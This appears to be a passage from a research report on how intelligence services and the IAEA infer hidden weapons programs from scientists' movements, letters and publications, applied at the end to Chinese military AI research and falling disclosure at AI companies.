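In June 1945 British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for the German program, had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues. Four days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it added that Gustav Hertz had flown to Moscow. Hertz was a Nobel laureate who had discovered how to separate isotopes by pumping a gas through very fine pores, a method called gaseous diffusion.

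American analysts had hoped to follow the Soviet atomic project through published papers but could not. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), open Soviet discussion of atomic energy had ended when the war broke out, and security grew tighter after 1945. By March 1948, CIA officers in the field were claiming that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. The German scientists working for the Soviets were easier to follow because they had relatives, former secretaries and colleagues in Germany.

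A German's departure for the Soviet Union was weak evidence of atomic work, because Soviet officials were recruiting many hundreds of Germans and Austrians for all sorts of programs. By the end of 1945 analysts could see that the Soviets were grouping well over a hundred technicians around a few good scientists for atomic work. The scientists' specialties helped narrow down what the work was. Riehl's presence suggested uranium metal, and Hertz's suggested isotope separation. The recruiters' identities were also informative, although sometimes only later. A "Colonel K. K. Kikoin" had persuaded Hertz to go, and in 1949 a Soviet defector's account allowed the CIA to identify the colonel as Isaak Kikoin, the physicist responsible for gaseous diffusion research in Moscow.

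Intercepting the scientists' letters was far more productive than trying to place agents in East German institutes. In October 1946 Riehl wrote from Elektrostal, a small town about 60 kilometers east of Moscow. Adolf Krebs, a German scientist whom the Soviets had flown to Moscow for a job interview without his consent, came back and defected. He reported that Riehl's group was producing uranium metal on a production scale and that Hertz was working on isotope separation by the Black Sea. After several such defections, the Soviets stopped telling East Germans anything about the scientists, strictly censored the scientists' letters, and gave all the scientists the same return address, a post office box in Moscow.

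British analysts located one group through its censored letters. Biophysicists under Hans Born had left Elektrostal in 1948, and nobody in the West knew where they had gone. In their letters, they wrote a great deal about the weather. The analysts compared their descriptions of particular days with weather charts of the whole Soviet Union and marked the areas that matched. After about a dozen comparisons, only a stretch of the Urals matched every description.

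A colleague's account of his journey to join the group narrowed the group's possible location further. He had spent 10 December in a city with an underground railway, which could only be Moscow. Two days later he reached a large town, waited there until the following evening, and then traveled five hours by train and two by bus. The analysts checked this against railway timetables. If he had been going to the northern Urals through Perm, for example, he could have caught a train the evening he arrived instead of waiting until the next. In 1951 they placed the group within 20 miles of Kyshtym, the site of the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

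By then the Soviet Union had had the bomb for two years. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which wrote the forecasts, had expected it much later. Its estimates, which Steury traces, changed as follows:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
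| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The American office had given 1953 as the most likely date, almost four years too late, and even the earliest date in its final estimate was about ten months too late. The British Joint Intelligence Committee's forecast of January 1951 was closer, but still well over a year late. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the American office repeated its 1953 estimate in a paper finished three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test.

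The analysts took the German scientists into account but thought a shortage of good uranium ore offset whatever the Soviets had gained from them, a view the British shared. They based this view on prewar geological surveys, which did not include deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were exploiting by 1946. They also assumed that the Soviets would take about as long to build a bomb as the Americans had, which underestimated how much the Soviets were helped by German expertise, espionage, and knowing that a bomb would work.

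Evidence contradicting the ore estimate was already available. Lowenhaupt recounts in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that in December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which manufacturers could use to extract uranium metal from its ore. American plants made only three to five tons a year. The CIA later obtained shipping papers for three carloads that left in July 1947 for Elektrostal, where the intercepted letters had already placed Riehl.

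The calcium was enough to make about 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts calculated that this implied two plutonium-producing reactors, but they decided that the Soviets could not have enough ore to run them and that the program was not going well. They were so confident in their ore estimate that nothing they learned about people or calcium could change it much.

Historians disagree about where the fault lay. Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence describes a successful effort against Germany followed by one against the Soviet Union that failed in collection, analysis and dissemination. Steury reports that a month after the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence blamed the ore estimates. He seems to have been right about uranium metal, because the estimators had set aside good information from the collectors. Lowenhaupt concedes that the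 test surprised the CIA by showing that plutonium production was much further along than it had suspected.

Western intelligence was watching the Germans, who wrote letters home, but Soviet physicists did the work that determined the date of the test. Even perfect knowledge of where the Germans were would probably not have revealed that date. A later CIA appraisal found that the Germans at Elektrostal had probably sped up the uranium work by 6 to 12 months. Employing them also freed Soviet scientists to concentrate on more sensitive work, especially weapon design.

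Lowenhaupt says that the early results of the tracking did much to encourage the US Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected one. The letters also helped analysts prepare to question the scientists after they came home, mostly in early 1955.

### Indian scientists in army uniform

The Soviet Union hid its foreign scientists by censoring their mail and moving them to remote towns. In 1998 India had to hide well-known scientists for only about a month. Outsiders already knew that India could build a nuclear weapon, since it had exploded a device in 1974, but not whether or when it would test again.

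In late 1995, American satellites had already picked up signs that India was preparing a nuclear test at Pokhran, a desert range in Rajasthan, although Burr (2013) calls the photographs "as clear as mud". India called off the test after American diplomats protested. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, notes that the protest may also have shown the Indians what American satellites could see.

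Indian Prime Minister Atal Behari Vajpayee approved new nuclear tests around 10 April 1998. K. Santhanam, one of the scientists in charge, described the preparations ten years later in *Games bomb makers played to keep the tests a top secret*, an interview with the news agency IANS. Between 100 and 120 scientists went to Pokhran with nearly 1,000 army engineers. All wore olive-green uniforms, because the range was full of soldiers and scientists in civilian clothes would have stood out to any local informer. The leaders used code names, with Santhanam as "Col. Srinivasan" and A.P.J. Abdul Kalam, the head of defense research, as "Col. Prithviraj". The team worked mostly at night and avoided moving about when satellites were overhead.

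The scientists hid their travel to the desert test site. *250-strong scientific team toiled secretly on project for four years*, Bedi's newspaper report from the week after the tests, cites official sources who said that scientists had been visiting the site in small groups for years. Many traveled under assumed names and changed trains, buses and cars on the way. Outlook India's *Omerta Code* reports that one missile project director told colleagues in Hyderabad he was going on holiday to Delhi, where it was 40 degrees. It also reports that two directors from the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, set out for different destinations and met at the test site. People in China's chip effort have reportedly traveled under assumed names since.

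India exploded three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May, and took American intelligence by surprise. The director of central intelligence, George Tenet, asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out why. His full report is still classified, but the CIA (1998) released a transcript of the press conference where he summarized it.

Jeremiah first blamed the assumptions of American analysts and policymakers, who expected the new governing party, the Hindu nationalist BJP, to drop its manifesto promise once in office, as they thought a Western party would. The manifesto had openly promised to "induct" nuclear weapons. Indian leaders, some of whom may not have known about the tests, told American officials that they were reviewing security policy and that no sudden steps were likely. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) lists a CIA paper of 13 April on the problems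 facing the BJP government, which suggested that a change in nuclear policy was not imminent. Vajpayee had approved the tests about three days earlier.

Preparations at Pokhran were also hard to distinguish from routine activity. Jeremiah said that many of the activities seen there in 1995 and 1996 had gone on throughout the decade, so it was hard to recognize what was unusual in the last few days. Activity at the site had a likelihood ratio close to 1 because it was common whether or not a test was coming. When Jeremiah put ten analysts on the old evidence for five days, they were able to begin piecing together signs that something might be happening. Before the tests, one analyst had been regularly assigned to the task.

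Jeremiah called India's concealment effective and attributed the surprise about equally to American failure and Indian success. He did not mention the uniforms or the false names, so it is unclear how much they contributed. They were meant mainly to fool informers on the ground, and Jeremiah described American human intelligence as seriously limited in general. Working at night and underground may have helped more, by hiding the preparations from satellites. The scientists' stories probably make the disguises sound more important than they were.

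Peierls's method would not have helped much either. A list published each semester could reveal that professors had left for years of war work, but not that a hundred people were away for a month, and a laboratory has no lectures to list. To notice their absence, an analyst would have needed a source inside the laboratory or help from a staff member's family. Even the wife of Rajagopalan Chidambaram, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, could not work out why he kept going to Delhi so soon after their daughter's wedding on 29 April.

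There were a few public signs. Outlook India pointed out after the tests that Chidambaram, who had been due to retire that year, had received a one-year extension. On 5 May the government had also brought Raja Ramanna, who led the scientific work on the 1974 explosion, back into the Atomic Energy Commission. Ramanna said that the tests took him by surprise. Governments often keep or bring back senior scientists when no test is coming, so these appointments would have justified raising an analyst's estimate of the chance of a test only slightly. The party's published promise was better evidence than either appointment, but American analysts had discounted it.

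## Scientific literature tested against known weapons programs

Flerov read American journals and Peierls read German lecture lists, each looking for signs of one suspected program. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely reads scientific literature for the more than 100 evaluations of states it does each year. It uses a system of accounts and inspections, called safeguards, to check that countries without nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium in civil use.

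The routine grew out of the failure of early safeguards, which concentrated on facilities that states had declared. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that these safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. The worst case was Iraq, where inspectors uncovered a hidden program after the 1991 Gulf War. Davis and Kay (1992) estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Allison and Herzog (2025) trace the agency's wider inspection powers to that discovery in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

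### What the IAEA reads and what states must declare

The agency set up a unit for open-source information in 1997. Three of its staff, Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, described how it works in *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration* (2009). Software filters thousands of items, and analysts look through hundreds of them every day. For scientific papers, the agency subscribes to specialist databases because ordinary search engines reach only a small fraction of what exists. The results go into a file on each state, and analysts compare them with inspection reports, satellite images and the state's own accounts.

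Papers are useful here because the agency can compare them with what the state has already declared. A state that adds an Additional Protocol to its ordinary safeguards agreement must declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the processes that take uranium from ore to spent fuel), even when the research uses no nuclear material. Ordinary safeguards track the material, so they would miss a laboratory testing a centrifuge without uranium.

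The standard text, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), has its strictest reporting rules for research that the state funds, authorizes or controls, or that is done on its behalf. The state must describe this work in general terms and give its location. For research without state involvement, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to report it, but only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing of spent fuel or the processing of certain wastes, such as those containing plutonium. The state also submits its approved plans for the next ten years, including planned research. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, with updates by 15 May each year.

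Suppose an analyst finds a paper on enrichment from an institute that the state never listed. The agency normally has to ask for an explanation first, and it may not draw conclusions until the state has had a chance to respond. If the answer does not satisfy the agency, it can ask to visit, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. At an undeclared location, inspectors start by taking environmental samples, which might contain traces of nuclear material. If the samples leave the question open, they can look around. Research that never used nuclear material would leave no such traces, so in this case the inspectors would probably need to look around.

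The declarations cover the fuel cycle, so a state need not list research on explosives or shock waves, even though bomb design depends on both. Allison and Herzog point out that the final stage of building a weapon is hard to observe because it can be done in a small laboratory. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states also choose which of the protocol's measures to accept, so this comparison is weakest for the states with the largest weapons laboratories.

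### The bibliometric procedure

Analysts begin with search terms. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Dunlavy, Bisila and colleagues (2020) describe how fuel-cycle experts write complex word searches, which they and other analysts refine over the years. These searches miss anything nobody thought to look for. In *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024) describe the same limit in the IAEA's searches, which depend on particular words being present. The agency has built prototypes that rank new documents by likely relevance and sort them by stage of the fuel cycle. Broad searches also bring in medical and industrial papers, which make a small change in weapons-related work hard to see.

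IAEA staff then extract authors, titles and affiliations and load them into link-analysis software, which shows who works with whom. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, 2014) tried this on records from the agency's own nuclear database, two commercial databases of papers and the European Patent Office. Mistakes at this stage can look like evidence or hide it. If an institute changes its name, it can appear to have stopped publishing. If two researchers share a name, one can retire unnoticed because the other's papers still appear under that name.

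The baseline is an estimate of what the institute would have published if nothing had changed. For example, an institute that usually publishes 20 papers a year on a topic might publish 8 this year. If papers on the topic fell by a quarter worldwide, the baseline is 15, and the unexplained shortfall is 7 papers instead of 12. If the institute's output on other subjects fell by the same proportion as its output on the topic, the likelier explanation is a budget cut or a database that has not caught up with recent issues.

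Monitoring many institutions at once produces false alarms, a problem Flerov did not have. Suppose an analyst monitors 500 institutes that average five papers a year on the topic, with papers arriving at random. Each institute has about a 0.7% chance of a blank year, so three or four will publish nothing in a typical year by luck alone. Requiring two blank years in a row cuts the expected number of false alarms to about 0.02, but it delays any warning by a year. The same trade-off applies to bibliometric surveys of Chinese AI, which cover far more papers.

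Missing names and unexpected co-authors need closer reading. If a team's specialist in rotating machinery disappears from its papers while everyone else keeps publishing, an analyst can infer more about the possible work than from a general decline. A steel researcher who starts writing with isotope chemists may have joined a centrifuge project, or may have a new interest or grant. Interpreting these changes requires knowledge of the field, and publication counts help mainly by showing where to look.

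### How far researchers have tested it

Two groups involving Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have worked with large samples. *Dynamic Network Analysis of Nuclear Science Literature for Research Influence Assessment* (Chatterjee, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 33,517 nuclear research papers from 2000 to 2019, mapping collaborations and topics to identify influential researchers and institutions. This helps establish baselines and spot unusual partnerships, but influence in open science is different from membership in a secret program.

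In *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*, Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024) tried to detect whether an author, organization or country was heading towards a nuclear technology before it got there. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal that best explains a sequence of actions. Here the actions were papers, in the order they appeared. A Bayesian calculation then assigned probabilities to the possible goals. They tried the method on 29,196 records from Scopus, a commercial database, and called the result a proof of concept.

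Their case study concerned a civil nuclear capability, which is the easier version of the problem because people developing a civil technology have little reason to hide the intermediate steps. A weapons program might withhold the papers that would reveal its goal, or let its scientists publish the ones that fit a harmless goal equally well. *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution Using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information* (Glenski, Ayton and colleagues, 2022) calls the problem "extremely challenging" because public data are noisy and incomplete.

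A convincing test would search the scientific literature of states whose weapons programs are now known, and of similar states that had none, using terms fixed in advance. It would count the programs found and the states wrongly flagged. Nobody seems to have published such counts for Iraq, Iran, North Korea or the Soviet biological weapons program. Without them, the method's likelihood ratio is unmeasured, and there is no good evidence for confident claims about its accuracy.

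The wartime fission papers are a very small substitute, with one correct reading (the American journals) and one probable false alarm (the Soviet journals in early 1942). When the Soviet Union started a serious effort in 1943, its journals had already been quiet for well over a year, so there was no new break in publication to notice. Three observations are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a silence can start for one reason and continue for another.

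### What known programs left in the literature

Iraq would be the obvious test because its weapons program ran from about 1981 to 1991 and employed thousands of scientists. The IAEA had no open-source unit at the time, so the failure to detect the program does not show that Iraq's scientific literature looked normal. An analyst could still count Iraqi papers from those years and check whether physicists or metallurgists stopped publishing as the program grew.

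Iraqi officials evidently believed that their reading could expose their weapons program. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes how they disguised purchases of books and reports that many libraries stocked. An agent abroad received lists of titles and bought back issues of journals on explosives, metals and shock waves. An observer might have learned more from such orders than from Iraq's own papers, since a team that stops publishing still has to read. The journals also covered the kind of weapons research that the Additional Protocol leaves out. Most of this reading now happens online, where a foreign observer could not see it without access to the publisher's records.

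Iranian researchers kept publishing on sensitive subjects. In *Iranian Nuclear Science Research*, Aftergood (2008) pointed to a bibliography of their open papers compiled by Mark Gorwitz, a private nonproliferation researcher. It covered isotope separation, which is the basis of enrichment, as well as nuclear physics and reactor safety. The list shows what expertise Iran had but is much weaker evidence of a bomb project, because Iran's enrichment program was already publicly known and its scientists would have written about isotope separation with or without a bomb project.

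North Korea is a poor test because its scientists have published so little in international journals that a halt in publication would be hard to tell from an ordinary year. Allison and Herzog mention the country's activities in the early 1990s as a case that exposed weaknesses in checking whether state declarations were complete. This isn't evidence for or against the scientific literature as an indicator.

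The Soviet biological weapons program is the hardest case to detect through publications. Part of it operated through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization. Zilinskas, who studied the program at the Monterey Institute, wrote that the larger and more important part belonged to the Ministry of Defense and remained unknown to outsiders, at least in the open literature. If a ministry trains its own people and never lets them publish, there is no drop in publications for analysts to notice. Staff at a civilian front can avoid such a drop by continuing to publish harmless papers under their real names.

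Outsiders learned about the Soviet biological weapons program mainly from people who had worked in it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik defected from Biopreparat and revealed that the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that later historians learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists than from declassified records. An unknown number of American intelligence reports are still classified, so analysts may have learned more from Soviet journals than the public knows.

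The low estimates are weak evidence that scientific literature is a poor guide to weapons programs, because few people were looking for them. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, recalls that after the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and lost staff who understood the subject. A revealing paper could therefore have gone unrecognized.

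The record therefore does not show whether weapons programs generally reveal themselves through silence or through continued publication. Iran shows that a state can have a sensitive program and a visible literature at once, while the disappearance of American fission papers remains the clearest case of a revealing silence. In practice, the IAEA relies on continued publication, and its analysts look for papers about work that a state has not declared. Unlike a gap in publication, a paper has an author, a subject and usually an address, which give the agency a question to put to the state and a place to visit. Scher thinks the same practice could be used to monitor public AI research.

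This reliance makes planted papers a concern. Open Nuclear Network's *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warns that deliberate falsehoods could compromise the analysis of scientific literature. Parada and colleagues quote the IAEA's worry about fake material made with generative AI. Generative AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to invent a series of plausible papers, which used to be work for a scientist.

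### Patents and secrecy orders

El Gebaly and colleagues regard patents as an early indicator because inventors often file an application before they publish elsewhere. But patent offices commonly publish applications about 18 months after filing, so outsiders lose much of that lead time.

A government can also stop publication altogether. The United States ordered inventors to keep many patent applications secret during the Second World War, and it still has the power to do so. These orders are easier to measure than missing papers because the government records what it withheld. After officials lift the orders, researchers can compare the secret applications with those that stayed public and calculate what share of each field was hidden.

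The fields the orders cover matter as much as the number of orders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country receives 10,000 applications a year and its government hides 100, including 60 of the 150 in one field. The national total falls by 1%, which nobody would notice, but the field loses 40% of its applications. An analyst who watches narrow fields has a fair chance of seeing that drop. It would show that the state considered the field sensitive, but private companies may have made all the inventions without any state program.

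### Programs that nobody has found

Tests against known programs leave out programs that stayed hidden. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had "zero known major failures" and caught the few known serious violations. But a system that missed a program completely would have the same record until someone else discovered the program.

Suppose ten states ran secret programs and six became known. Revealing papers appeared in three of those six states and in none of the other four, which is partly why those four programs stayed hidden. A study of only the known programs would put the method's hit rate at 50%, when the true rate is 30%.

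Researchers can reduce this bias by testing the method on programs that were exposed in other ways, such as by Pasechnik's defection. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that inspectors in Iraq got major revelations after General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programs, defected in August 1995. Some bias would remain, because large programs have more potential defectors and also take more authors out of the journals. A method that did well on Iraq could therefore still miss a team of fifty.

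Hindsight also makes the method look better than it is. Someone who knows that Iraq separated isotopes with electromagnets will search for papers on electromagnets, which an analyst in 1985 might not have thought to do. The list of false alarms is unreliable as well. If an institute stops publishing in a country thought to have no weapons program, a study will count it as a false alarm, even though the institute may host an undiscovered program.

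## Research papers as evidence of secret or military AI work

The IAEA can check a paper on uranium enrichment against what the state has declared. No inspectorate collects declarations of AI research, so analysts can compare a revealing AI paper only with government plans, company announcements and other papers. Even so, open papers have revealed a good deal about what the Chinese state wants from AI and what its armed forces are trying to build. The most striking decline in publication in recent years has been at American companies, and the reasons seem to be mainly commercial.

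### Two surveys of Chinese work on general AI

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published two detailed surveys of Chinese work on general AI. William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert for open-source analysis of China, and Huey-Meei Chang wrote both with colleagues. They define general AI as software that can handle new situations with little guidance, whether or not it resembles human intelligence.

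In the first survey, *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) asked who in China was working toward this goal. They described about 30 organizations, chosen for their standing, published research and stated aims. The work fell into three areas: machine learning, AI modeled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers. They proposed a permanent "watchboard" to follow Chinese AI and give early warning of advances. They conceded that they might have missed "some transformative development happening in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight".

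In 2023 CSET published the second survey, which tested such statements of intent against scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. CSET divided the subject into a dozen topics, such as memory, reinforcement learning and common-sense reasoning, and wrote Chinese and English search terms for each. It then searched several databases, including China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large private collection of Chinese academic journals.

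They then gave each paper two points if an expert thought it significant, and one point each for a good journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. They searched for the names of everyone who had written a paper with at least three points, and found about 130 more papers. Further searches by funding code, subject code and leading scientist brought the collection to 850.

The papers covered all twelve topics and came from more than 2,000 authors at 370 Chinese and 62 foreign institutions. They included work from 17 of the 20 organizations the first survey had singled out for their public statements. Those 17 averaged about 25 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. The study concluded that China's claim to be pursuing general AI was genuine, that the work drew on a broad pool of talent centered on Beijing, and that foreign collaborators supported it but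 did not drive it.

The survey's figure for Beijing is probably too high. It credits five Beijing institutions with 587 papers, or 70% of the collection, but 587 is the sum of their separate totals, so a paper that two of them wrote together counts twice. The 370 institutions in the survey average 3.9 papers each, which adds up to about 1,440 credits for 850 papers, and the five Beijing institutions hold about 41% of those credits. Beijing is still clearly the largest center.

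A more serious problem is that the survey has no comparison group. Computer scientists in Britain or Canada also write about memory and reinforcement learning, and a similar search there would probably find papers on every topic too. Such papers are nearly as likely to exist without state direction as with it, so they are weak evidence of it. They do show that China has capable people working on the subject.

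Official documents give better evidence of state direction. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) traces the goal of general AI from the national AI plan of 2017 through a Beijing city program of 2023 to a Shanghai notice of April 2025 that named separate branches of general AI to pursue. This national AI program is publicly declared, so there is no need to infer it from missing papers. Johnson is arguing against commentators who think Beijing mainly wants to spread applied AI through the economy. The survey of 850 papers cannot settle that dispute because it deliberately left out thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars and drones.

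The survey lists other limits. States usually keep strategic research to themselves, so the open record may be incomplete. Experts chose which papers to include, and outsiders cannot reproduce their judgments. The survey concentrated on research that imitates human cognition and did not focus particularly on large language models.

The 2023 survey's focus on human cognition looked unfortunate once DeepSeek, a Chinese company, startled Western observers with a language model in early 2025. The survey could not have found DeepSeek, which was not founded until 2023, but a search built around human cognition would have been a poor way to look for it anyway. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) concluded from this that the United States and its allies had no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI. They also followed up one lead from the 2023 survey, which had suggested,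 on limited data, that researchers developed general AI in Beijing and tested it in Wuhan. The later study describes two Beijing-led projects in Wuhan.

### Papers by authors in the Chinese military

Papers are more direct evidence of military work when the authors name a military employer. CSET counted AI papers by China's security forces from 2010 to 2020 and found that output rose, especially after 2017, and that most of it appeared in Chinese-language venues. Two parts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) with a reputation for driving its AI development published little. They may have kept their research secret, or mostly set requirements and paid others to do the work. They had not published steadily before, unlike the American physicists whose sudden silence on fission Flerov noticed.

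Newer reviews look at what the papers contain. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a 2024 Reuters report by Pomfret and Pang, described a paper on ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool. The paper's six authors came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. They had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's publicly released model, using 100,000 records of military dialogue. They claimed ChatBIT outperformed models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not define performance or say whether the tool was in use. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities, and a Meta executive doubted that so little data could have achieved much.

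In October 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and found work on automatic target recognition and battlefield decision support (Taipei Times, 2025). Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed. The Decoder's *Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research* describes a DeepSeek-based system from Xi'an Technological University. Researchers there said it could analyze 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. Their claim is good evidence of their aims, but much weaker evidence that the system would help a commander.

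NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* reports on a newer Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, many of them supplied by the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington. The papers and patents describe distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare in Beijing, wanted help with sensitive military source code but could not routinely run it through a foreign model. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model to run entirely on military networks.

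The papers gave the researchers' unit number, the problem the unit was working on and its dependence on an American product. GPT-3.5 and the version of Llama used for ChatBIT were well behind the best models by the time the papers appeared. The papers therefore suggest that military researchers were openly adapting other people's models. They contain no sign of a secret laboratory building its own frontier model, although such a laboratory would be the least likely to publish.

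An author's military affiliation proves that the author works for the armed forces, or at least claims to, but not that the work is for weapons. Rankless' *Chinese People's Liberation Army*, an automated index, lists about 7,200 papers under the PLA's name, including 1,700 in molecular biology and 1,200 in surgery. Rankless' *PLA Academy of Military Science* shows a similar pattern at the academy behind ChatBIT, with 179 papers in surgery and 32 on drones. The totals are rough because the index probably misses many Chinese-language papers, but armies plainly employ many doctors. A rise in papers with military affiliations therefore means little until someone sorts them by subject.

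A civilian affiliation can also hide a military connection. Wang Feiyue, one of the most frequent authors in the 2023 survey, holds senior posts at both the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the National University of Defense Technology. A search for military addresses would miss any paper on which he listed only the Academy. The military also gets much of its AI from outside organizations. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied the PLA's use of civilian suppliers in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. According to their figures, as reported in Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*, 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 named 1,560 organizations, 338 of which won more than once.

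American research needs the same caution. Hannas, Chang and Chou note that two scientists who now lead general-AI work in Wuhan received numerous grants from defense-oriented US agencies while they were professors in Ohio and California. An analyst in Beijing who treated every such grant as a sign of a weapons program would have greatly overestimated the number of weapons programs in American universities.

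Purchasing records can supplement research papers as evidence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Such requests show what the buyers wanted, and award notices show which suppliers they chose. At RAND, an American research institute, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) read more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers to learn how the military thinks about AI. None of these sources reliably shows which AI systems are in service.

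Purchasing records may also be getting harder to use. NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*, drawing on research by the security company Recorded Future, reports that China has tightened control over information about what its military and intelligence agencies obtain. Recorded Future could often see purchases of models and servers but not their purpose. It did find that DeepSeek's technology had entered military procurement by the end of February 2025, about two months after DeepSeek released a model to rival ChatGPT.

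### How leading companies stopped describing their models

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of text used to train it. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave test results but left out the model's size, hardware, training computation, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The report still listed its contributors, whom Baker and colleagues later counted at 287. A foreign analyst could therefore see who had worked on the model but not how they had built it, whereas wartime secrecy in the United States had hidden both.

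In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made publishing harder after a long tradition of open research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the design behind most current language models.

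Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the scientists, the company held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The scientists are anonymous, but they agree that the motive was commercial.

Companies also published less detailed product documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model.

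The most systematic data come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored some companies, including xAI and Midjourney, for the first time. The cases of Google and Meta, which do not depend on the scoring, also suggest that disclosure has declined.

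Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers that offered their code and used open data rose from 11% to 64%. The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. Papers with company authors were about as well documented as academic ones.

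One possible explanation, according to Coakley and colleagues, is that companies now submit mainly work that no longer gives them an edge. If so, the average conference paper became more open while the most valuable methods went unpublished. An analyst who measured secrecy by how well published papers were documented would have concluded that it had decreased.

### Chinese reports and model weights

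Several Chinese developers have remained more open. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, explains the design and gives the computing time of the final training run, but leaves out the cost of earlier experiments. The company also released the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so others can run and adapt it. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models.

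This openness has limits. Stanford HAI, whose 2025 index covered DeepSeek and Alibaba, describes the whole industry as opaque about training data, training computation, and the use and effects of its models. A released model shows what a company achieved, but its weights alone do not reveal the data or failed attempts behind it.

A newcomer has commercial reasons to publish, much as Joliot published early in 1939 to attract money for nuclear power. Free models win users whom an unknown foreign company would otherwise struggle to reach. The Chinese state also favors the practice. Johnson reports that in June 2025 the industry ministry called for "high-level AI open-source communities".

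Continued publication is therefore poor evidence against a Chinese national AI program. If the state encourages publication, companies inside its program will publish as freely as companies outside it, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. The military may also have less need for its own hidden laboratory when it can download a capable model for free. It could then use AI extensively without anyone having to stop publishing.

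### American silence as seen from Beijing

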